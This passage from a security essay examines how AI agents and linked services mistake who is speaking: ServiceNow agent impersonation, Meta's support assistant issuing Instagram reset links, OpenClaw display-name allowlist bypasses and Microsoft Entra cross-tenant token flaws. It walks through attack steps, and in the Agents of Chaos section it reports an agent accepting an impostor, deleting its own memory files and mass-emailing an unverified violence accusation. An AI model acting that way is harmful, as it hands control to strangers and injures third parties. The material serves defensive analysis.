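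Separate secrets are still worth having because they let a company tell which integration it is dealing with. The company can then decide whether to trust that integration to identify its users. A chat service that requires employees to log in may deserve this trust, but an outside agent that has not authenticated anyone does not.

Costello rejects one suggested fix, requiring everyone to log in through single sign-on. This would have blocked the last step of his demonstration, but an attacker posing as an administrator could have told the agent to allow direct logins again or to create a new interface that needed no login.

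AppOmni's other recommendations require no extra proof of identity, but they would have limited what an attacker could do through impersonation. AppOmni advises companies to review agents before deployment and remove those they no longer use. ServiceNow's own management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow accepted the report and credited Costello with the finding.

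AppOmni had also tested an attack on ServiceNow that no form of account linking would have stopped. As CyberScoop describes it, a user with few permissions put instructions into data fields that a more privileged user's agent later read. That agent then used more powerful agents to carry them out. Account linking would not have helped because both users had genuine accounts and the instructions reached the agent as data. ServiceNow said that the behaviour was an intentional design choice and clarified its documentation.

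### Password resets through Meta's support assistant

In the ServiceNow attack, the outsider supplied the victim's email address. In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by supplying their own.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a flaw in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask for a password reset link by email. The system did not properly check that the address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to strangers. A recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

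The error concerned the recipient, as in message 3 of the payments example. A reset link works for whoever opens it, so the address it is sent to determines who gets the account. The support system had permission to issue links for any account, and it used that permission for people who had no right to the accounts they named.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people in its filing on the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) page. According to the filing, the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents, puts the number of affected accounts at about 34,000. Attackers got into about 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The hijacked accounts included one that had belonged to the Obama White House.

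Even the lower figure may include some accounts that nobody stole. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It called the result an upper bound because some of the people who entered those accounts may have been the rightful owners. If Meta counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is also an upper bound, although this week in security reported that "at least 20,225 people" had their accounts compromised.

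Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video posted on Telegram by pro-Iran hackers who claimed to have carried out the attacks. In it, the attacker uses a VPN to make his connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. He then asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address and receives a one-time code there. This broadly fits Meta's explanation, but Meta described a reset link and did not mention anyone adding a new address to the account.

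The letter does not mention location either. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a claim that the assistant used location to decide whom to help. If so, the system relied on another detail the requester could choose.

Engadget also reported claims by security researchers that the attack worked against accounts with two-factor authentication. Those early claims were probably wrong. The hackers, who had reason to exaggerate their success, said the attack had failed against such accounts, and Meta wrote in its letter that the successful logins were limited to accounts without it. On Instagram, an attacker with a new password still had to go through the login page, which required the second check. The ServiceNow attack avoided the login page until the attacker already had an administrator account.

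It is less clear when the attacks ended. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that more users lost their accounts after a Meta spokesperson announced a fix, though some of them may have been discovering earlier thefts. It also reports that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. According to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan, Meta paused one password-recovery experiment and left its other support products running.

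Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". A spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared support bots to human staff whom attackers can talk into granting access. If Meta is right, the attackers did not need to persuade the model of anything, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links. Meta's explanation is more specific than Goldin's, but it is the company's account of its own software.

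Meta says that when it relaunches the tool, the system will compare the email address with existing account information before starting a reset. That would stop the attack described in its letter, but an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox would need another way to prove that the account is theirs.

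## Display names on lists of trusted senders: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control by messaging it on chat apps such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. It can run commands, read and write files, and operate a web browser. The project appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in late January 2026, after a trademark dispute. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub.

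OpenClaw relies on the chat platforms to log people in. For each platform, an adapter receives messages and checks whether the sender is on `allowFrom`, a list the owner writes. The adapter passes only messages from listed senders to a central program, the gateway, which starts the agent.

In the ServiceNow attack, the only evidence of the user's identity was an email address that the attacker supplied. OpenClaw's adapters usually have better evidence, because the platform identifies the account that sent each message. But the message also includes a display name that the account holder chose, and several adapters grant access based on that name.

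### A study of 470 security advisories

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) examined 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories into ten categories by the part of the system that contained the flaw, and mapped each category to the stages of an attack at which an intruder could exploit such flaws. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the repair.

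The "channel input interface", where outside messages enter the system, accounted for 119 advisories, or 25.3%. Only the gateway's network interface had more, with 121. The researchers attribute the high number to the 15 supported platforms, each with its own adapter and checks. A recurring cause, they add, was that adapters based access decisions on sender fields that users can change.

Not all 119 advisories are name-matching flaws. The study breaks down only the 35 that this category contained in February, not the 84 added by April. Of those 35, 13 (about 37%) involved changeable names on lists of allowed senders. In another ten, the adapter failed to verify that a request came from the chat platform. The remaining 12 described adapters that leaked credentials or let outsiders insert content into the agent's input.

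The totals count reported flaws and are weak evidence of how often attackers used them. The number of advisories rose partly because OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted security researchers.

### Matching on a name as well as an identifier

Suwansathit and colleagues examine the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers. Each message from it carries two fields about the sender. Nextcloud assigns `actor.id` when someone creates the account, and it never changes. The other field, `actor.name`, is a display name that users can change whenever they like. If L is the owner's list, the adapter originally allowed a message when

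actor.id ∈ L or actor.name ∈ L

Suppose the owner puts "alice" on the list, meaning the account whose permanent identifier is alice. Another user on the same server then changes their display name to "alice", which requires no special permission. The impostor's identifier doesn't match the entry, but their display name does, so the adapter accepts the message.

The owner in this example was careful to list a permanent identifier, but this did not help because the adapter also compared display names with the list. The impostor did not forge anything. Nextcloud reported the impostor's correct identifier with the message, and the adapter accepted the sender even though that identifier was not on the list.

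The developers had deliberately allowed matches on names as a convenience. Their automated tests checked that the feature worked, so they passed even though it was unsafe. The fix deleted the second condition and stopped passing the name to the function that checks the list. It also removed "name" from the kinds of match the function can report, so any other code that still expects one will cause an error when the program is built.

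Telegram's adapter had a similar flaw because it accepted senders listed by username. Every Telegram account has a permanent number, and its holder may also register a username such as @alice. Unlike a display name, a username can belong to only one account at a time, but if Alice gives hers up, whoever claims it next matches the owner's list. An identifier on such a list has to be unique and stay with the same account. After the repair, the developers reversed the test for usernames, so it now passes only if the adapter blocks a sender listed by username.

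The other advisories in the group of 13 describe the same mistake on platforms including Google Chat, Feishu, Matrix, Discord and iMessage. Suwansathit and colleagues say the mistake recurred because each adapter was developed separately. They argue that one shared function for choosing the sender's permanent identifier would have prevented all 13 flaws. This seems plausible, since the platforms already supplied the right identifiers. However, every adapter would have to use the function, and an error in it would affect them all. Names cause similar trouble when an agent uses them to choose a recipient, as in the Agent2Agent protocol.

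### The Discord flaw and four others like it

Repairing one adapter left others vulnerable. Discord gives every account a permanent user ID, but before version 2026.5.7 OpenClaw could match an entry in `allowFrom` against a display name instead. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), lists this flaw as CVE-2026-53849 in its vulnerability database and reports that an attacker could change their display name to match an entry and gain access intended for someone else.

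OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry of 16 June in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10. An attacker needs only an ordinary Discord account and a name from the list, and the victim does not have to do anything. The attacker would have to know or guess the name, but the name of an agent's owner is seldom secret. The entry classifies the problem as authentication bypass by spoofing, which describes this flaw more accurately than "unnecessary privileges" describes the ServiceNow flaw.

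Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* describes a separate flaw in the same list. OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, and two different names could simplify to the same form, so an impostor would not need to copy a name exactly. If the simplification dropped punctuation, for example, "al.ice" would match an entry for "alice".

Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found the display-name flaw in Discord and four other flaws. According to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), he used an AI tool to look for recurring patterns in OpenClaw's earlier vulnerabilities. The maintainers had already fixed the display-name problem on Telegram, but VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* lists Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams as platforms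 where it persisted. On Zalo, the changeable name belonged to a group, so messages from the wrong group could reach the agent.

Suwansathit and colleagues had already counted advisories for Discord and Matrix among their 13, so the same kind of mistake was found more than once on the same platforms. The maintainers have since fixed all five and now match on identifiers, but they kept a setting, `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, that turns name matching back on. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed it among the options that owners should leave off in normal use.

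### Looking up a name at start-up

A gate that compares only permanent identifiers can still admit the wrong person if it got those identifiers by looking up names. According to VPN Central, the Slack flaw occurs at this stage, when OpenClaw sets up the list and matches names to accounts.

Suppose the owner lists "Alice Chen" and the program converts names to identifiers each time it starts. Alice's account is U1. An attacker, Mallory, has account U2 in the same workspace.

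1. Mallory changes her display name to "Alice Chen".
2. The owner restarts the program, which asks the platform for the account with that name.
3. Two accounts now match, and the program picks U2.
4. The program stores U2 as the identifier of an allowed sender.
5. Mallory changes her name back.

From then on, the gate correctly compares the sender's permanent identifier with its list, and Mallory gets in every time. She needed the false name only during the lookup, and anyone who inspects her messages later will see her real name. Checking names at start-up is still somewhat safer than checking them with every message, because an impostor who takes a trusted name after the lookup gains nothing until the next one. But a mistake made at start-up lasts until the program looks the name up again, which may never happen.

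The Telegram repair involved a lookup of this kind. Owners had usernames on their lists, and dropping support for them would have locked out people entitled to access. The developers therefore added a tool that looks up the Telegram account behind each username and writes its number into the list. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this a necessary part of the repair. But the tool can only find the current holder of a username. If Alice gave up @alice and a stranger took it before the owner ran the tool, the tool would replace the unreliable username with the stranger's permanent account number.

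For Slack, SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* recommends replacing names on the list with user IDs, which appear in each person's profile. That works if the owner knows whose profile it is. Alice could read out her ID in person or over the phone, so the decision wouldn't depend on her display name.

### An impostor in a new private channel

The flaws so far were in code that compared the wrong field. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which the language model itself had to work out who was speaking. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines, with email accounts, access to Discord and few limits on the commands they could run. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it messages.

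In Case 8, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the name and the tone of the messages as evidence of ownership. When asked to shut down, it began to comply. It then followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

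A Discord user ID is the same in every channel, so the mismatch that exposed the impostor in the first attempt was also present in the second. But the attempts differed in more than the channel. In the first, Ash had just refused the same person several times and had good reason to look closely when "Chris" suddenly appeared. The comparison shows only that Ash checked the user ID once, when it was already suspicious, not that it normally did so.

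The method worked again after the two-week period. In Case 11, a researcher posed as Chris and told Ash that a named man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several recipients asked the researcher about it.

Other attempts to claim authority failed. In Case 12, a researcher sent an agent text formatted to look like a system command, including made-up administrator tags and notices that its safety filters were off. The agent rejected over 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". This looks like the correct rule, and Ash broke it in Case 8, where the claim of authority was only a name. But the requests in Case 12 were also suspicious. One asked for instructions on starting a car without its key, and others tried to make the agent spread false warnings to other agents. The agent may have refused because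 of these requests, regardless of who sent them. An owner might well ask an agent to shut down or delete its files, so the requests in Case 8 gave Ash much less reason for suspicion.

In Case 15, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and told the agents to ignore the impostor. Both agents correctly refused, since the real Andy still controlled his accounts. But they checked by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still Andy, and an impostor who had taken over the account would have given the same answer.

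Doug and Mira had relied on the owner's Discord ID, as the repairs to OpenClaw's adapters require. That ID identifies an account but does not show who is using it. The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that anyone allowed to choose the test could choose one they were able to pass. This is a sound reason for refusing, but refusing would also have shut out a real owner who had lost his account. To help such an owner, the agents would need a recovery method that Andy had set up before the dispute and that did not depend on Discord or his email.

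Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and did not try to measure how common they were. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. Case 8 therefore shows that a copied name could be enough to pass as the owner, but not how often it would work. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the different outcomes in Cases 8 and 15 could come from the models as well as from the attacks.

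### OpenClaw's reply that the agent serves one owner

OpenClaw's maintainers do not claim to protect people who share an agent from one another. In May 2026 their documentation assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model". The current *Security trust model* broadens this to "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" for each gateway, and advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so the maintainers normally take no action on reports that the software lacks separate permissions for each user.

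This is a good answer to much of *Agents of Chaos*. The researchers gave attackers direct access to the agents and far more power over the machines than the default settings allow. In a later web version of the study, Shapira and colleagues call their set-up "homebrewed" and acknowledge that it did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. By the maintainers' standard, the impostor already shared Ash's authority before changing names.

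The answer does not address the flaws in `allowFrom`. Someone who ran OpenClaw alone, with only their own name on the list, was exposed to any stranger who could reach the agent on Discord and copy that name. A one-user agent depends on the list to keep other people from using it. A mistake is also more serious, because by default a trusted single operator's agent can run commands on the computer without asking for approval.

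The maintainers appear to agree, since they published advisories for the display-name flaws and fixed them. The Discord notice, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, says the flaw does not change the trusted-operator model, but makes an exception for anyone who gets past an allowlist. OSV's *OpenClaw* has a matching notice for Slack, also rated 8.6 for severity.

The reply is also less persuasive when the agent is meant for more than one person. OpenClaw's July documentation lists group chats and use by several people as supported, provided they trust one another. Colleagues can trust each other not to attack the agent and still have different rights to payroll records. A list of allowed senders does not enforce those differences, just as a valid login did not enforce them for the shared calendars.

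### Checking the sender before the model reads the message

Telling the agent in its instructions that Chris is the owner does not give it a way to verify that a message comes from Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the instructions, which Ash could have reliably compared with the sender's ID in any channel. But the model would still have to make that comparison each time and follow the result regardless of what the message said, and it might fail to do so because it does not firmly separate instructions from data.

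Before a message reaches the model, ordinary code can check whether the user ID that the platform attached to it is on the list. Flattery, urgency and a copied display name don't affect the result. Neither does moving to a new channel, because the check doesn't depend on an earlier conversation. If the code rejects the message, the model never receives it and can't be persuaded by it.

If the list had contained only Chris's ID, the adapter would have blocked the impostor's messages. Ash was supposed to talk to other people as well, so it would also have needed a check at the tools, where code would compare the requesting account's ID with the owner's before shutting down the agent or deleting its files. The maintainers similarly recommend that an owner first decide who may talk to the agent, then limit what it can do, and assume throughout that someone may manipulate the model.

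The model should also be unable to change the list. In Case 8, Ash could edit its own instructions, and the impostor used this to reassign control. An advisory on OSV describes a related flaw, which let an agent change OpenClaw settings that should have been off limits. The earlier code blocked certain settings and allowed the rest. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent can change only a few permitted settings. The maintainers' reason is that the model "is not a trusted principal".

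A check in code is reliable only if the user ID comes from a reliable source. In the ten advisories about unverified requests, adapters accepted messages without verifying that they came from the chat platform. An attacker who could reach such an adapter could forge a whole message, including the sender's permanent ID, which would then be a self-asserted field like any other. One adapter, for the telephone and messaging service Twilio, had an option that skipped this verification in some configurations, and its documentation described the option as "less secure". The fixes removed such exceptions and require a valid authentication code on every request.

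An OpenClaw agent can also receive prompts from another agent, without a chat platform in between. OpenClaw used to store these prompts as though a user had typed them. An attacker who had influenced one agent could therefore use it to send instructions to others, which could not tell them from a user's requests. After the fix, OpenClaw's code records whether each prompt came from an outside user, another agent's session or the system itself, and adds a short note for the model when it came from another session. Suwansathit and colleagues propose that code also use the recorded origin to decide whether to allow a tool call, so that the decision does not depend on how the model reads the note.

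Even a message from an approved sender can include text from someone else. If Alice replies to a stranger's post and mentions the agent, OpenClaw may pass the quoted post to the model along with her reply. Under the default setting in May 2026, the model received such quotations and earlier messages in the thread whether or not their authors were on the list. Owners could change the setting to allow only text from approved senders.

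## Signed tokens with claims the caller could choose: Microsoft Entra

OpenClaw's adapters get a sender's identity from a chat platform, while business applications often get it from a signed token. When an employee logs in to an outside application with a work account, an identity service checks the login and gives the application a token, which is a short signed statement about the employee. Microsoft's identity service is Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. Each customer organisation has its own directory there, called a tenant, which holds its users, groups and applications.

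Security researchers have found two ways for someone in one tenant to pass as a user in another. The attacker could set up a tenant and get a token that Entra had signed, so neither attack required a forged signature.

### Issuer, subject, audience and other claims

A token is a list of named values, called claims, with a signature over the whole list. Applications check it against a public key that Microsoft publishes. A slide from the security conference TROOPERS (2025) shows a decoded login token with these claims, among others:

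| Claim | Content in the example | Who determines the value |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | A web address for Entra that includes the tenant's identifier | Entra |
| Subject (sub) | An identifier for the user, different in each application | Entra |
| Audience (aud) | The identifier of the application that should accept the token | Entra |
| Tenant (tid) | The tenant's identifier | Entra |
| Expiry (exp) | 65 minutes after Entra issued the token | Entra |
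| Email (email) | eric@fabrikam.com | The tenant's administrators |

The signature covers every claim in the token, but Entra assigns the tenant identifier itself and only copies the email address from the tenant's directory. Microsoft's reference page, as reproduced in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), calls the email claim the "reported email address" and warns that it "isn't guaranteed to be correct".

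An application also has to check that it is the token's audience, because a token issued for one service could otherwise work at another.

### An actor token inside an unsigned token

Microsoft's own services sometimes act for users too. For example, Exchange, its mail service, may need to create a group in the directory for someone. It did this with an undocumented credential called an actor token. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), by Dirk-jan Mollema, founder of the Dutch security company Outsider Security, describes these tokens in detail.

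Entra signed the actor token. Its claims identified the service that had requested it (here Exchange), the tenant in which Entra had issued it and the interface it was meant for. Another claim marked Exchange as trusted to act for other identities. No claim identified a user, so Exchange named the user in a second, unsigned token that contained the actor token. Anyone who held the actor token could write anything in the outer token, and so could act as any user of the tenant until the actor token expired after 24 hours.

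Entra's signature identified only Exchange. As with ServiceNow's chat integrations, the receiver had only the service's own assertion about the user. Microsoft might have found that acceptable if only Exchange could obtain the token, but a tenant's administrator could add a login credential to Exchange's account in that tenant and use it to request an actor token. Mollema did this in his own test tenant and told The Stack that it would be trivial for an attacker who knew the method to do the same in a trial tenant.

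The flaw that let him leave his own tenant was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing a tenant's directory. The outer token identified a tenant as well as a user. Let A be the tenant in the signed actor token and B the tenant in the unsigned outer token. In effect, the interface accepted a request if:

1. Entra's signature on the actor token was valid;
2. the actor token marked its holder as trusted to act for others; and
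3. the user in the outer token existed in tenant B.

The Azure AD Graph API did not check that an actor token came from the same tenant as the user being impersonated. An attacker could therefore use an actor token from their own tenant to impersonate any user in any other tenant.

Mollema came across this in July 2025 while preparing conference talks on actor tokens. He was changing fields one at a time to see which mattered, and when he changed the tenant, he expected the interface to reject the token. Instead, he got an error message that the user did not exist in that tenant, which meant the interface had accepted the token and looked up the user. When he entered the identifier of a real user in a second test tenant, the interface returned the data he requested.

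Azure AD Graph verified a token from tenant A and then looked up permissions in tenant B, even though the signed token already contained the information it needed. Message 1 in the payments example got through in the same way.

### How far an attacker could have gone

An attacker who impersonated an ordinary user could read most of a tenant's directory, including personal details, group memberships, security policies and recovery keys for encrypted laptops. An attacker who impersonated a Global Admin, the most powerful role in a tenant, could also make changes, such as creating accounts, giving them any role and using them to log in to the organisation's email, documents and cloud servers. Conditional Access, the feature that lets an organisation restrict logins by device or location, did not apply to actor tokens, so no customer could have prevented this by changing its settings.

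The attacker needed two values to fill in the outer token, and neither was secret. Anyone can look up a tenant's identifier from its domain name. The user's identifier was an internal number that Entra assigned in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one within minutes or hours. This number was permanent, like a Discord ID, but supplying it did not prove that the caller was that user.

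An attacker did not need to guess users' identifiers, because guest accounts exposed them. When one organisation invites a user from another, its directory stores the guest's identifier from the home tenant, and other members of the inviting organisation can read it. An attacker could use that identifier to impersonate the guest in the home tenant and find more guests in its directory. Because the number of reachable tenants would grow at each step, Mollema believed an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, what was needed to compromise most tenants in the world. He tested the individual steps in his own tenants but never ran the whole chain, so the speed is his estimate. He also could not test Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments, which use their own signing keys.

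### Severity, missing logs and the repair

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft asked him the next day to stop testing. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July and published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September. Mollema published his account of the flaw on 17 September.

Microsoft's *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw critical. Microsoft first scored its severity at 9.0 out of 10, then raised the score to 10.0 on 18 September, the day after Mollema's post, saying it had wrongly marked the attack as highly complex. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue, classifies the flaw as "Improper Authentication". This is reasonable, since the interface accepted an identity that nobody had authenticated.

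The advisory states that nobody exploited the flaw. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response team told The Stack that the company had "found no evidence of abuse". Outsiders can do little to check this. Entra kept no log of requests for actor tokens, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests either, except in a limited preview, so an attacker could have read a directory without leaving a record that its owner could see. Elastic, which makes software for searching security logs, reports that logs for this interface became available only in early 2026.

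Changes to a directory did usually appear in the audit log, but the entry paired the impersonated administrator's login name with Exchange's display name. Mollema used this mismatch to write a search for signs of abuse. He had to exclude changes to groups because some Microsoft products produce the same mismatch in normal operation. A customer who did not know about the mismatch would have seen what looked like ordinary changes by an administrator.

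Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Gallagher described the fix as a code change in the "vulnerable validation logic". On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped applications from requesting actor tokens for Azure AD Graph with the kind of credential Mollema had added. According to Mollema, this effectively limits these tokens to Microsoft's internal services. As described, neither step signs the outer token. A Microsoft service that holds an actor token can presumably still choose which user to act for, as could anyone who stole the token.

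Microsoft had acknowledged the underlying weakness a few days before Mollema's report, when Naresh Kannan, one of the company's deputy security chiefs, warned in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* about services that can impersonate users "without providing any proof of user context". He wrote that more than 200 engineers had removed over 1,000 such arrangements. Microsoft described this programme as 78% complete in a progress summary based on its November 2025 report. It also said standard software libraries now validated more than 94% of the Entra tokens used inside the company, which reduces the risk from custom code. Suwansathit and colleagues proposed a similar shared function for OpenClaw.

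Microsoft also planned to close Azure AD Graph, and announced in *Important Update* (Bash, 2025) that applications would lose access from early September 2025. But Elastic found in 2026 that most tenants could still query it.

### nOAuth: a valid login with someone else's email address

In June 2023, the identity company Descope disclosed a different way to cross between tenants, which it called nOAuth. The fault is in the outside application that receives the token.

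Suppose Alice works at Fabrikam and uses a personnel system that finds her account by her email address, alice@fabrikam.com. Mallory has her own Entra tenant. She gives one of its users Alice's email address and logs in to the personnel system as that user. Entra issues a signed token in which the issuer, tenant and subject correctly identify Mallory's user, but the email claim contains Alice's address, which Entra copies from Mallory's directory. The personnel system verifies the signature, looks up the address and opens Alice's account.

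Woodruff (2025), writing for the security company Semperis, explains that Entra doesn't require the email field of a user record to match a domain the tenant owns, because organisations invite guests whose addresses belong to other companies. Alice's employer can't block the attack with multi-factor authentication or login rules, because Mallory never logs in to its tenant.

The risk is greater when an application lets people log in through several services, such as Google and Microsoft, and treats logins with the same email address as one person. Descope, which concentrated on these applications, recommended that they pause the first login from a new service and send a confirmation link to the email address, which Mallory would not receive.

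In May 2023, before Descope published its findings, Saeed Akhter, a Microsoft product manager, warned developers that the email claim was unreliable because a tenant's administrator could set it to any value. After the disclosure, Microsoft's *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023) told developers never to use the claim for authorization. Microsoft began removing unverified addresses from the tokens of most applications, and made this the default for applications registered after June 2023. Developers can restore the addresses, and some older applications still receive them.

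### Semperis's test of 104 applications

In late 2024 Semperis began testing whether the attack still worked. Microsoft's Entra gallery had 1,017 applications that used OpenID Connect, the relevant login standard, and Semperis tested the 104 that let anyone sign up without going through a salesperson. For each one, it created a "victim" account from one tenant and tried to enter that account from another. It succeeded with nine applications, or about 9%, including a personnel system likely to hold private data.

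In October and November 2025, Woodruff tested 38 more applications and found two that were vulnerable. Together with the first sample, that makes 11 out of 142, or about 8%. More than two years after Descope's disclosure, the mistake was still fairly common among the applications tested. The 8% isn't a rate for business software in general, because the first sample contained only products with open sign-up. SecurityWeek calculated that 9% of 150,000 applications would be about 13,500, but the 150,000 was a guess. Woodruff later wrote that the total is impossible to know.

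One application in the second group had permission to read and send its users' email through Microsoft 365. OpenID Connect handles the login, and a related standard, OAuth 2.0, handles the permissions a user gives an application over data held elsewhere. The application stores the resulting credentials and can use them when the user is away. Semperis, acting as the attacker, logged in with the victim's address and sent email as the victim through the application. The application was a confused deputy because it sent the email for the attacker using a credential the attacker never saw.

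Microsoft rated the November finding moderate and closed the case in December 2025. Semperis calls the risk severe because the method is public and simple, and customers of a vulnerable application can only press the vendor for a fix or stop using the product. Customers may not find out about an attack, because the attacker's login appears in the application's records and not in their own tenant's. Some vendors wrongly believed they had fixed the problem.

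Microsoft can reasonably argue that the applications are at fault, because their developers ignored its documentation. It has also said that it may remove vendors from the gallery if they don't fix their software. But customers still have to depend on developers they can't supervise. Semperis asked Microsoft to stop sending unverified email addresses in tokens, and noted that applications could request a user's address separately after login. This would remove the address from the token that identifies the user, though a careless developer could still use the separately requested address to find the account.

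### Which claims identify a user

Microsoft's current advice is to identify users by claims that neither they nor their administrators can change. An application can use either of two pairs:

- issuer and subject (iss, sub), which identify a user within one application; or
- tenant and object identifier (tid, oid), which identify the same user in every application.

The first pair suits an application that keeps its own data, and Microsoft recommends the second for applications that share data. Both include the tenant, because an identifier from one organisation should not give access to another's data. In the Fabrikam example, Mallory's token would have the wrong tenant and the wrong user identifier, so the personnel system would treat her as a new customer.

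According to Microsoft, a service that receives a token should check the audience, the tenant, the subject, and the application acting for the user. A service that checks only that the token comes from the right tenant and contains an object identifier could admit every automated program in that tenant as well as every employee.

The same page warns against using email addresses or preferred user names for authorization. It adds that even the user principal name, a login name that is unique at any moment, often changes. A company might give a departed employee's login name to someone new, just as a stranger can claim an abandoned Telegram username.

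Microsoft's *Optional claims reference* also lists a claim showing whether the owner of an email address's domain has been verified. The claim would expose Mallory's false address, since she does not own Fabrikam's domain. It would not help against a dishonest administrator at Fabrikam or make the address permanent. When Woodruff tried to turn the claim on in 2025, Entra's settings reported that it was not valid, but it still appeared in the token.

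An application that already identifies users by email address has to switch them to tenant and object identifiers, and the switch can repeat the original error. If the application records the identifiers from the next login that contains Alice's address, Mallory may log in first and permanently take over her account. OpenClaw's tool for converting Telegram usernames had this weakness. Sending a confirmation link to Alice's mailbox before the change would prevent the takeover, if she still controls the mailbox.

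### Fields outside the signature and unverified fields inside it

| | Actor tokens | nOAuth |
|---|---|---|
| What Entra signed | The service and its tenant | The whole login token |
| What decided access | The tenant and user in the outer token | The email address |
| Was that field signed? | No | Yes |
| Who chose its value? | The caller | The administrator of the caller's tenant |
| Missing check | The two tenants match | The tenant and user identifiers match the account |

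Requiring Exchange to sign the outer token would have achieved nothing if the attacker controlled the key, because the attacker could have signed the false tenant and user too. Comparing the tenants keeps the attacker inside its own tenant. To establish which user in that tenant is involved, the receiving service needs evidence from a party that authenticated the user, such as a token that Entra issued when the user logged in.

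With nOAuth, Entra had authenticated the user and signed every field in the token. The developer mistakenly treated the signature as confirmation that every claim was true, but for the email address it showed only what the tenant had reported to Entra. More cryptography would not help, because the developer has to know how the issuer obtained each value, and that information is in Microsoft's documentation, not in the token.

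### Agents that work for several organisations

An agent sold to other businesses is in much the same position as the vulnerable application with access to email. It may store credentials for thousands of mailboxes and calendars, and must choose which to use for each request. If it looks them up by email address, Mallory's login gives her Alice's mailbox. Woodruff points out that an attacker can do only what the application's own screens allow, because the credential itself stays hidden. An agent that accepts open-ended instructions lets the attacker do much more, such as search years of email for a contract and forward it.

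An agent's internal services can repeat the actor-token flaw. If the service that holds the credentials trusts the one that runs the model and accepts whatever tenant and user appear in a tool call, text that manipulates the model may be enough to change the tenant or user. Both values should come from the verified login token and pass to the tool through ordinary code, so that the model can't set either one.

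Microsoft now issues tokens designed for agents. According to Microsoft, these tokens have separate claims for the agent making a request and the user it acts for, as standard delegation tokens do. A log can therefore record both without the confusion that actor tokens caused. Each token also belongs to one tenant, and an agent's identity cannot be used outside that tenant.

That limit still depends partly on the receiving service. Microsoft instructs receiving services to check the issuer, audience and expiry, to determine whether the agent is acting for a user or on its own, and to enforce the boundary between tenants. The actor token also contained a signed tenant identifier, and Azure AD Graph let the request through because it did not compare that identifier with the tenant whose data it was returning.

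## Tasks sent to the wrong agent: names in the Agent2Agent protocol

An agent that sends a task to the wrong agent can leak private data to a stranger, even if nobody has impersonated the sender. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), every agent has a human-readable name. Some programs use that name to decide where to send a task, although the receiving agent's operator chooses it and can change it.

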